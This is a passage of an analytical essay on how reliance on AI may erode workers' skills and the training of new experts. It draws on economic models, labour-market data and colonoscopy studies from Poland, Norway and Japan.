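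But other people can't read a private chat. A public answer came with a date, objections from other programmers and sometimes a warning that it no longer worked with a newer version. KIberblick describes teams in which five people ask their AI agents the same question and get five slightly different answers, none of which reaches the team's shared notes. If the AI's developer does collect what they learned, they get it back as the AI's answer and have one fewer independent source to check that answer against.

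## Why would a firm knowingly let its workers' skills decline?

A firm's workforce, unlike the public record on Stack Overflow, has someone in charge. A manager who sees staff losing the ability to work without AI can tell them to use it less, and the firm would benefit from the skills they kept.

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) shows that a manager who foresees the whole decline may still let it happen, because AI raises output at once and skill fades over years. Other managers perhaps don't see the decline. An MIT Sloan article suggests that businesses rushing to adopt AI may be overlooking its long-term effects on institutional knowledge, and better information would help those businesses.

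### Output, practice and skill

In their model, a worker does a share *u* of her work with AI and the rest without it. Her output is

*y* = (1 − *u*)*S* + (*a* + *bS* − *cu*)*u*

*S* is her skill. The term *a* is the part of AI's benefit that does not depend on skill, as when an AI drafts a form letter that anybody could send. The term *bS* is the part that grows with skill, as when a good lawyer gets more out of an AI draft because she spots its weak arguments. As she gives more work to AI, each further task is less suitable for it, and *c* sets how quickly the benefit falls.

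Skill grows with practice and fades without it. Each year it changes at the rate

*κ*(*F*(1 − *u*) − *S*)

where *F* is the skill she would reach with constant practice and *κ* is the speed of both learning and forgetting. Someone who uses AI for an eighth of her work therefore ends up with seven eighths of her full skill. If *κ* is 0.3 and she stops using AI, half of the lost skill returns in about 2.3 years.

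### A worked case

Suppose *b* is 1, so that using AI doesn't change how much skill contributes to today's output. Let *F* and *c* also be 1, and let *κ* be 0.3. The worker discounts the future at 0.1 a year, a rate Caosun and Aral associate with planning a ten-year career.

Losing one unit of skill lowers her output by one unit a year at first, and by less later as practice restores the skill. The discounted total is 1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 2.5 units of output. Using AI for all of her work would reduce her skill at a rate of 0.3 a year, so the discounted loss per unit of AI use is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. She adopts AI if *a* exceeds 0.75, and uses it for a share (*a* − 0.75)/2 of her work.

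In the long run, however, each unit of AI use lowers her skill by a full unit. She counts only 0.75 of that loss because it arrives slowly. Her long-run output is 1 + *u*(*a* − 1 − *u*), which is below its starting level of 1 until *a* exceeds 1.25.

If *a* is 1, she uses AI for an eighth of her work. Her output immediately rises by 11%, then declines as her skill fades. It drops below its starting level after about seven years and ends 1.6% lower. By her own reckoning, the early gains still outweigh the later losses by about eight weeks of her original output.

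Giving up AI after her skill had settled would also be unattractive, because output would fall at once from 0.98 to 0.875 and she would need another seven years of practice to get back to 0.98.

This loss is not in itself a market failure. The worker knows what will happen and gets both the gain and the loss, so if she freely chose to use the AI, she must expect to be better off overall. People make similar choices when they borrow money or take a well-paid job with poor prospects. Someone who gave distant years the same weight as this one would refuse AI at a benefit of 1, but a discount rate of 0.1 is not reckless.

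### When somebody else decides

The choice becomes a problem when some of the harm falls on someone other than the person who makes it. Caosun and Aral call AI use an "augmentation trap" when it leaves the worker worse off over her lifetime than no AI at all.

One reason is that the manager who makes the decision may leave before the skill is gone. The table holds *a* at 1 and varies only the manager's horizon, which is 1 divided by their discount rate. The last column shows the value of the results at the worker's own discount rate.

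| Horizon of whoever decides | Work done with AI | Output at once | Output in the long run | Worker's lifetime output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 12.5% | +11% | −1.6% | +1.6% |
| 5 years | 20% | +16% | −4% | +1% |
| 3.3 years | 25% | +19% | −6% | 0% |
| 2 years | 31% | +21% | −10% | −2% |
| 1 year | 38% | +24% | −15% | −5% |

The trap begins when the manager's time horizon is shorter than about three years and four months. An output target that the worker can meet only with AI has the same effect as an order to use it. Shareholders who hold the firm for decades can lose in the same way if they pay managers for quarterly results. The worker may also be the one with the short horizon, for example if she needs a promotion this year.

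Under a manager with a one-year horizon, the worker loses 38% of her unaided skill but only 5% of her lifetime output, and that 5% may be too little to make her fight the policy. In the model, though, she receives the full value of everything she produces. If the firm kept most of the early gain, she would be worse off than the table shows.

The other cause is that skill can have value outside the firm. A worker may be able to take it to another employer, or may value understanding her own field. Suppose the manager is now as patient as the worker but ignores this outside value. In the worked case, the trap begins when a unit of skill is worth more than an extra sixth of a unit of output to her. At exactly one sixth, she would have used AI for a sixteenth of her work instead of an eighth, and at one third she would not have used it at all.

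When a skill is worth a lot outside the firm, a worker loses more if it declines, but she may also be better able to resist the decline. Caosun and Aral compare two software engineers. One works in a city with many employers and can leave if her firm's way of working erodes her skill, while the other works in a company town and has little leverage. If enough workers can leave, firms may have to protect their skills or pay them more to make up for the loss. The model covers only one firm and one worker, so it cannot show how far the job market would correct the problem.

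Workers' freedom to leave would not protect strangers. In the example of the ten clinics, the expert was worth more than twice as much to the other clinics as to her own. If her value to the other clinics also rises with her skill, this outside value is far above one sixth, and she ignores it even when she decides for herself how much AI to use.

### Five regimes

Caosun and Aral sort uses of AI into five regimes by how much the decision-maker uses AI and whether long-run output is higher or lower than without it. The last two columns give the values of *a* that produce each regime when *b* is 1, each for a different value of *c*, which is how quickly AI's benefit falls as people use it for more of their work.

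| Regime | Caosun and Aral's example | *a* if *c* is 1 | *a* if *c* is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Plumbing, complex negotiations | below 0.75 | below 0.75 |
| Some AI, lower output | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafts | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.75 to 1.05 |
| Full automation, lower output | Customer service scripts | never | 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Some AI, higher output | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI | 1.25 to 2.75 | never |
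| Full automation, higher output | Data entry, form letters | above 2.75 | above 1.15 |

When *c* is small, AI is nearly as useful for the last task as for the first, so people who start using it soon use it for everything. A larger *b* makes the fourth regime more likely, because skill then stays valuable alongside AI. The examples are illustrations, and Caosun and Aral did not measure *a* or *b* for these jobs. They also stress that the regime depends on how a firm builds AI into the work, so the same tool can help in one office and harm in another.

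As AI improves, *a* tends to rise. A firm that enters the second regime may therefore leave it before the losses occur, which is a good reason not to treat the long-run figures as a forecast. But workers often become more passive as they get used to a tool, which lowers *b* even if the software stays the same. The model also leaves out any skill that AI use builds. For example, a programmer who stops writing routine code may become better at designing whole systems.

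Independent expertise can decline even in the regimes with higher output. In the worked case with *c* equal to 1, an AI with a benefit of 2 raises long-run output by 23% but cuts the worker's unaided skill by more than 60%. With a benefit of 2.75, output rises by 75% and the worker loses all unaided skill. The model assumes that the AI's work is as valuable as it looks, so it does not account for the loss of people who could check that work.

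### Why beginners and experienced workers can part for good

When *b* is above 1, skilled workers gain the most from AI and use it the most. If heavy use erodes their skill, they gain less from AI and go back to practising. All workers with the same potential end up at the same skill level.

When *b* is below 1, AI partly replaces skill, so beginners gain most from it and use it heavily. Heavy use keeps them from building skill, which makes AI even more attractive to them. Experienced workers use AI little, so they keep practising and have less and less reason to use it. If AI replaces skill strongly enough, the two groups' skill levels never converge.

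In this example, *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.15, the other values are as before, and each worker chooses once between using AI for everything and never using it. If a beginner with a skill of 0.5 uses AI, her output rises at once from 0.5 to 1.1, then declines to 0.85 as her skill disappears. Without AI, her output would be higher after a little over five years and would eventually reach 1. At a discount rate of 0.1, she still prefers AI, while a colleague with a skill of 0.9 prefers to work without it and reaches full skill. Workers switch from preferring AI to preferring to work without it at a skill of 0.8, though this threshold would move somewhat if they could also use AI for part of their work.

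Small differences in incentives can have large effects on workers' skills. A manager with a horizon of eight years instead of ten would also automate the experienced colleague's work. Caosun and Aral prove more generally that a shorter horizon raises the level of skill a worker needs to avoid losing it, so some workers who would reach their full potential under their own policy would lose all their skill under the firm's. If those workers are mostly young, the firm will later have to find its experts elsewhere.

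### When workers also choose how hard to try

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) reaches similar conclusions, but the result doesn't depend on a manager. In its model, a worker's output depends on her skill, her effort and AI assistance, and she puts in effort only as long as it is worthwhile to her. AI lets her put in less effort, and because she learns through effort, she also learns less.

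In a made-up example, workers are either novices, with a skill of 0, or experts, with a skill of 2. Each worker's input is the sum of skill, effort and AI assistance. Output equals input up to 1. Beyond that, output rises half as fast and further effort is no longer worthwhile. Novices become experts at a rate of 0.1 plus their effort, and experts become novices again at a rate of 1.

| AI assistance | Novice's effort | Share who are experts | Novice's output | Expert's output | Average output |
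|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 52% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 46% | 1 | 1.63 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 9% | 1 | 2 | 1.09 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 9% | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.34 |

Better AI never lowers the output of a novice or an expert, but average output falls from the second row to the third because so few experts remain. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. In the last row, AI is good enough to make up for the missing experts. A study comparing people of equal skill with and without AI would show only benefits in every row.

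In Aouad and colleagues' main model, workers ignore the effect of today's effort on tomorrow's skill. That would make the decline a mistake, which is a weaker basis for the argument than Caosun and Aral's. But Aouad and colleagues also extend the model to workers who look ahead. In that version, low-skilled workers try harder, but better AI can still reduce output.

Aouad and colleagues add a second cause that Caosun and Aral leave out, which is that AI sometimes fails. Suppose a worker must decide how hard to work before she knows whether the AI's answer is any good. A finished job is worth 1, and the effort of doing it herself takes away 0.3, leaving her with 0.7. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, relying on it is worth only 0.6 on average, so she does the work herself and every job gets done. If a better AI succeeds 80% of the time, relying on it is worth 0.8, so she leaves the work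 to it and a fifth of the jobs fail. That choice is better for her, but it might be worse for a client who bears the failures.

Whether workers keep their skills depends partly on whether they can recognise bad output. Suppose an AI does 80% of jobs correctly, and experts can always tell when it has failed but novices never can. Experts then step in for a fifth of the jobs and keep learning from them, while novices do no work and learn little. Aouad and colleagues prove that the workforce can split into a skilled group and an unskilled one, with few people in between. In their model the split comes from workers' unequal ability to judge AI, whereas in Caosun and Aral's it comes from AI that replaces skill. Using independent expertise to correct AI therefore partly maintains that expertise, but only in people who already have some.

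The two models differ on which skills are most at risk. In Caosun and Aral's model, they are the skills that people build and lose slowly, because an impatient manager heavily discounts a slow loss. If *κ* were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the range of *a* that lowers long-run output in the worked case would widen from 0.75–1.25 to 0.5–1.5. Aouad and colleagues expect more trouble with skills that fade quickly, such as knowledge of a new programming library, because people must work constantly to keep them. They disagree partly because Caosun and Aral use one rate for both learning and forgetting. A skill that takes years to build and fades within months looks vulnerable in either model.

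### What a firm would have to measure

A firm cannot tell from output alone which regime a job is in, because output rises at first in all four regimes with AI. When *b* is 1 and full skill is 1, output ends up above its starting level only if the immediate percentage rise in output is larger than the percentage of work handed over. In the worked case, output rose by 11% but the worker handed over 12.5% of her work, so she ended up below her starting point. This test assumes that handing over a tenth of the work reduces skill by a tenth, which may be far from true. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied beginners who used AI for unfamiliar tasks and found that those who stayed mentally engaged kept more of their learning than those who delegated.

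A firm would therefore have to measure skill directly, by having people work without AI before introducing the system and at regular intervals afterwards. Caosun and Aral propose a trial that randomly varies how much workers use AI, or how they use it, and tests them without it every six months. To estimate *κ*, the firm would also need to measure how fast skill returns when people stop using AI.

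Patterns of use give a rough idea of *b*. AI probably rewards skill if experienced staff use it more than juniors do on the same task, and probably replaces skill if juniors use it more. Caosun and Aral tried a broader measure, the importance of judgement in each occupation according to the US job database O\*NET. Among seven experiments with enough data, this measure separated the three in which AI mainly helped weaker workers from the two in which it mainly helped stronger ones. These experiments were few and short, and they do not show whether skill later declined. Caosun and Aral found no comparable measure of *a*.

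To tell a free choice from a trap, a firm needs to know who sets the level of AI use, how long that person expects to stay and what the skill would earn elsewhere, even if it has good estimates of *a*, *b*, *c* and *κ*. Staff turnover, bonus periods and outside job offers give some indication. Testing workers without AI takes up working time now, but the results matter most several years later, so managers with the shortest horizons have the least reason to do it.

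## Will enough new experts be trained, and can anyone tell who they are?

A firm that lets its workers' skills fade can hire experts from elsewhere, as long as other firms still train them. Long before AI, economists doubted that firms train enough people.

### Who pays for training

In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker distinguished specific skills, which are useful to one employer, from general skills, which are useful to many. A firm has good reason to pay for training in specific skills. In a competitive market, it won't pay for training in general skills, because a rival can hire the trained worker away by offering her the full value of those skills. Since the worker receives that value, she has reason to pay for the training herself, usually by accepting a low wage while she learns.

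Suppose a year's training uses senior lawyer time worth 40 and raises the trainee's output over her career by 100. During the year she does routine work worth 60. She needs a wage of at least 20, which she could also earn elsewhere. The firm can pay her 20 and break even, because her work covers both her wage and the senior lawyer's time. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, law firms do something similar by charging clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review.

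Some firms do pay for general skills, as many German firms do for their apprentices. Acemoglu and Pischke explained this in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998). Other employers can't easily judge how good a trained worker is, so her pay rises by less than her output. If training raises her output by 100 but her pay by only 70, whoever employs her keeps 30. If half of all trainees leave, the firm that trains her can expect to get 15 of this, so it will accept a loss of up to 15 on her training. It ignores the other 15, which goes to firms that hire the leavers, so it still trains too few people. It also ignores anyone outside her workplace who benefits from her ability to catch AI errors, like the other nine clinics in the earlier example.

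Now suppose AI takes over most of the routine work, leaving the trainee with work worth 25. The firm would lose 35 by training her, more than the 15 it can hope to recover. Training her would still produce a total gain of 65, which is 25 + 100 minus the 60 that her lessons and time cost. She might be glad to borrow against her future pay, but a bank may be unwilling to lend because it can't repossess a skill if she fails to repay.

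### How long an apprenticeship can last

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) studies this bargain over a whole apprenticeship. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes AI's two effects on it as a rising floor and a rising ceiling. The floor is how much a trainee must know before she can do anything better than AI can alone. The ceiling is what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help.

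Their main result is that AI's effect on training depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below *e*, the senior has less knowledge to sell, the apprenticeship gets shorter, and further advances in AI can end it.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. A trainee hands over everything she produces until her training is complete, but she can leave at any time with what she has learned. Both sides discount the future at 10% a year. The firm teaches her just slowly enough that she never gains by leaving, so her output grows by 10% a year. A longer apprenticeship gives the firm more years of work, but she must start at a lower level. The firm does best with a ten-year apprenticeship, in which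 she starts at 1/*e*, or 37%, of her final output.

If AI already does the work at that level, the firm has to teach her more at the start and has less knowledge left to trade for her labour.

| Fully trained output compared with the floor | Length of training | Firm's gain, if the ceiling hasn't risen |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 times or more | 10 years | 100% |
| 2 times | 6.9 years | 94% |
| 1.5 times | 4.1 years | 73% |
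| 1.2 times | 1.8 years | 41% |

The firm's gain also rises in proportion to the ceiling, so in the third row, AI that made fully trained people 36% more productive would restore it. An apprenticeship can therefore survive when the ratio is below *e*, but its survival is not guaranteed.

Rayo suggests that universities could bring students above the floor before they start work, by teaching general principles that help them direct AI and judge its output. That would help firms, but somebody would have to pay for the extra education.

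### Who the next generation learns from

Training can get worse even if every young person still finds a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) is about tacit knowledge, the practical judgement that people can't fully write down and must learn by working with someone who has it. In the paper's model, people are novices for one period and experts the next, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as her mentor.

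In Ide's numerical example, each expert at first needs 1.7 novices to do the tasks that machines can't. There are as many novices as experts, so the top 59% of experts employ all the novices. Automation then reduces the need to 1.2 novices per expert. The best experts take on fewer novices and the remaining novices learn from less skilled experts, so the top 83% of experts now train the next generation.

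| Periods after the change | Output compared with no new automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 1 | +41% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | about the same |
| 4 | −16% |

Each period in this example lasts about ten years. Output keeps growing, but by 10% per period instead of 30%, because the best experts' methods spread more slowly.

Experts who automate take only part of this loss into account. The very best experts already have more applicants than places, even at the lowest wage a novice can accept. Novices would pay to work with them but have no money and can't borrow. When such an expert replaces a novice with a machine, she gains the extra output but ignores part of the income the novice would have earned later. Ide proves that automation can therefore reduce total welfare if people give enough weight to the future.

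Automation helps training if it lets the best experts take on more work. In the example, those experts would have to run about 1.4 times as many projects to employ as many novices as before. New tasks that need people also help, and so does automating chores that teach nothing, such as fetching files, while trainees still sit in on client meetings.

The decline in the table depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from their mentors. Ide acknowledges that AI might let novices learn from a broad range of examples and ask for guidance whenever they need it. As evidence that mentors matter, Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues, which found that young software engineers at a large American firm got more feedback and later wrote better code when they sat near experienced coworkers. But the evidence that AI is moving novices to weaker mentors is so far only anecdotal, such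 as reports that graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

### A simulation of one firm

Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model of fading skill to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors do the tasks that people have documented well enough for AI to help a lot. Seniors do the rest, and juniors can become seniors only by practising that work without AI. The simulation runs from November 2022 to 2050, and the table shows several versions that differ in how much AI helps.

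| Version | Largest fall in junior jobs | New seniors formed in 2035, compared with 2022 | Work lost for lack of seniors in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes juniors 33% more productive | 11% | 52% | 5% |
| AI makes juniors 49% more productive (main version) | 19% | 36% | 9% |
| AI makes juniors 89% more productive | 35% | 11% | 20% |
| Main version, but AI stays useful for a larger share of the work | 38% | 0% | 26% |

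In the main version, junior jobs reach their lowest point in 2027 and then partly recover. Juniors grow from 58% to 66% of the staff by 2035, while the firm produces new seniors at about a third of the earlier rate. Nearly all of this drop comes from juniors handing their work to AI. If they used no AI, the rate would be 98% of its 2022 level. The firm runs short of seniors from 2032, but by 2035 it loses only 1.5% of its work to the shortage, while saving about a fifth of the wage bill.

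Giving juniors a fifth of the hardest work to do unaided raises the formation rate to 59%. It also reduces output in 2035 by about 4%, which a manager who cares mainly about the next three years would be unlikely to accept.

These results depend on several inputs that nobody has measured, including how fast AI learns the seniors' tasks and how much of their work is specific to the firm. The 2027 date follows from the speed of AI adoption that Catrinescu assumes. Catrinescu also holds wages and demand for the firm's output constant, although cheaper output would probably attract more customers. In the main version, the number of seniors at the firm is falling by mid-2026, whereas American payroll data show steady or rising employment of experienced workers.

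The projected shortage of experts depends most on the assumption that only unaided practice produces them. A junior who works with AI and has to answer for its mistakes may learn a good deal about how it fails. Catrinescu leaves open whether this could replace unaided practice. If it could, most of the shortage might disappear.

### What has happened to young people's jobs

The strongest evidence of a decline comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

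Catrinescu reports from the study that employment of this age group fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by 10% in the less exposed ones. The 19% gap compares these two groups and isn't the share of jobs lost. The decline was concentrated where AI automates work rather than helping people do it, and where the work relies on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. That pattern fits the theory better than a general slump would.

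Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms instead of occupations. According to Ide, they found that junior employment fell by 9% at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment was unaffected. Firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

Evidence from other countries is weaker. The Banque de France (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada (2026) found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The European Central Bank attributes the weak job market for young people in the euro area to a cooling economy.

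These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Hiring can fall for years before employment falls noticeably, especially where dismissing people is difficult, and AI may have spread at different speeds. But an economic slowdown also reduces hiring first, because firms can save money by not recruiting, without dismissing anyone. A fall in junior hiring therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause.

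Some employers are instead hiring more junior staff. IBM announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly so that it would have enough senior staff later. It redesigned the jobs to involve less coding and more contact with customers.

### Fewer juniors, or fewer experts?

Most juniors never become senior experts. Suppose a profession hires 100 juniors a year and 20 of them eventually become experts. If it hires 19 fewer and the same share of the rest become experts, it ends up with about 16. If those 19 would have left for other careers anyway, it still gets 20. If it hires all 100 but they learn at the rate in Catrinescu's main version, it gets about 7. Payroll records can't distinguish between these cases because they show who has a job, not what they are learning.

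People who miss out on one job may learn the same profession elsewhere or later, though a late or poor start can have lasting effects. Ide cites Oyer's finding that economists who graduated in weak job markets started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. To find out whether AI is reducing the supply of experts, researchers would have to follow young workers into their next jobs, record whom they work with and test what they can do unaided.

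Lovett expects the risk to be greatest in professions where AI does the tasks beginners learn from and where the same things are hard to learn in a classroom. Nurses and builders learn largely through physical work, so AI threatens their training less.

Brookings' commentary *Borrowed expertise* (2026) calls the fall in junior hiring a coordination failure. It also notes that senior staff know things about their firm's clients and history that no outsider could bring. This partly weakens the free-rider argument, because in Becker's theory a firm has good reason to pay for knowledge that only it can use. A firm that still doesn't train may have managers who focus on the short term, as in the augmentation trap, or may doubt that it will need so many senior people in 15 years.

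### When good work no longer shows who is skilled

People also need a reason to become experts, and part of it is that employers will recognise and reward them. Brookings notes that a memo a junior analyst writes with AI's help can look just like one a colleague wrote unaided.

Suppose it takes effort worth 10 to learn a skill that raises a worker's output from 20 to 40. Half of all applicants have the skill. Employers judge applicants by a sample of their work and pay them what they expect them to produce. If the sample leads to the right judgement 90% of the time, skilled applicants earn 12.8 more on average than unskilled ones, so learning the skill is worth the effort. If AI reduces this accuracy to 80%, the difference falls to 7.2 and learning the skill is no longer worth the effort, although it still adds 20 to output. The difference shrinks because skilled people produce a good sample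 less reliably and employers pay less for a good sample.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied such a loss of information on Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for one-off jobs. Applicants for coding jobs state a price and write a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before language models were widely used, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised an applicant's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Most bids were between $30 and $250. Tailoring took time, and applicants who spent that time were more likely to finish the job successfully.

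After language models spread, employers gave much less attention to how well a proposal was tailored, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, workers had put less effort into the better-tailored ones.

Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier data and used it to simulate the same market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they couldn't replace the lost information. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for less able workers, so they would have little reason to pay for a better way of recognising skill.

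The simulation removes all the information in proposals and keeps everything else fixed. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs on the same website, which introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. Using the tool raised the tailoring of letters by 1.31 standard deviations, and people whose earlier letters were less tailored gained most. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from an employer fell by 52%.

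Employers adapted by relying more on applicants' work histories. The correlation between an applicant's reputation score and a reply rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed. This is some evidence that the market kept working, but these measures could stay the same even if employers hired less able people. The data end in September 2023, five months after the tool appeared.

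A work history is harder to fake than a letter, but beginners don't have a work history. The change may therefore favour established workers over beginners, who already have less routine work to offer in exchange for training.

Experiments found a smaller loss of information. Columbia Business School reports that generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. In the field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but didn't get them more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good human-written letters more, which helps skilled writers only if recruiters can identify those letters.

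All of this evidence concerns job applications, mostly short ones. Professions such as surgery have other ways to recognise skill, including supervised exams, licences and long probation periods.

Weaker signals of skill can give firms more reason to train workers. In Acemoglu and Pischke's theory, a firm pays for training in general skills because outsiders can't see how good its workers are. If AI makes skill even harder for outsiders to see, rivals will bid less for a trained worker, and her employer will keep more of what she produces. But her reward for learning falls by the same amount, and her employer gains only if it can still judge her skill.

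### Recognising someone who can check AI

Results from everyday work do little to distinguish experts from imitators like those who applied to the ten clinics. Suppose an AI is wrong in one of every 100 cases on average. An expert reviewer catches 80% of its errors, while an imitator approves everything. After 100 cases, 82% of such experts will have let no errors through, compared with 37% of imitators. If the AI improves to one error in 1,000 cases, those figures rise to 98% and 90%. Better AI therefore makes it harder to tell from results which reviewers have the skill to correct it.

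An employer can learn much more from a test of known AI errors. This expert would catch about eight out of ten errors, and the imitator would catch none. Only people who know the right answers can write such a test, so a profession needs to prepare one while it still has enough experts.

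## Do professionals who use AI lose the ability to work without it?

Several teams have measured how well people work without AI, either by taking it away or by switching it off for part of their work, but no one has yet tested a whole profession on known AI errors. People may do badly in these studies because they have lost a skill, never gained it, or still have it but have stopped using it.

Suppose a doctor finds 80 of every 100 growths before AI arrives, and a year later finds 65 when the AI is off. If she finds 80 again as soon as she knows a colleague will recheck her work, she still had the skill but needed a reason to concentrate. If she needs six months of practice to get back to 80, she had lost the skill. A trainee who found 50 before AI and still finds 50 has lost nothing, but if trainees without AI have meanwhile improved to 65, he has missed out on that improvement. Testing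 him before and after would show no change, so researchers need a comparison group to detect the problem.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They then used it on some days and not on others.

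Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all of them done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

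A hospital could easily overlook a fall like this if it compared only colonoscopies done with and without AI in the later period. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those done with AI and 22.4% of those done without it, which looks like a gain of 2.9 points, but both rates are lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group also used AI on other days.

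### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with more patients may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, which would help explain why detection was lower even with AI.

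After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before AI was introduced. But researchers can adjust only for recorded information, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. A comparison with similar centres without AI would have been useful. If detection there had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same winter, AI could explain only about 2 points of the 6-percentage-point drop at the centres with AI.

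The fall was also much larger among the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%. By a rough calculation, those five women account for two thirds of the missing detections. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest.

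*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports another published objection, that doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before. This is somewhat reassuring because advanced adenomas are the more dangerous kind. But they are rare, and the data are also consistent with a fall of almost half in the number found per patient.

The speed of the decline is also a reason for doubt. In an example from Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who did half of her work with AI would lose less than 4% of her skill in three months, whereas detection in Poland fell by 21%. Either doctors with decades of experience lose skill much faster than the example assumes, or most of the fall had another cause.

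### Colonoscopies in Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a replication found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

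| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The Norwegian study does not refute the Polish one, because Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after AI had been permanently removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after AI is removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

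The Norwegian result is not very precise either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors did their last colonoscopies an average of about 17 months after their first, and ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

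*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years and 4,712 patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed became better at it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

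*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Skills that people have but do not use

If the Polish effect is real, inattention would explain its speed better than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI helped them look for polyps. In another experiment on breast cancer screening, doctors were worse at detecting cancers when they expected support from a computer.

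Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable reading. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to the other parts. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might take more care to bring every fold of the bowel into view. This could be a good use of her time while the AI is on, but it leaves patients worse off when the AI is off or wrong. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had redirected their attention this way.

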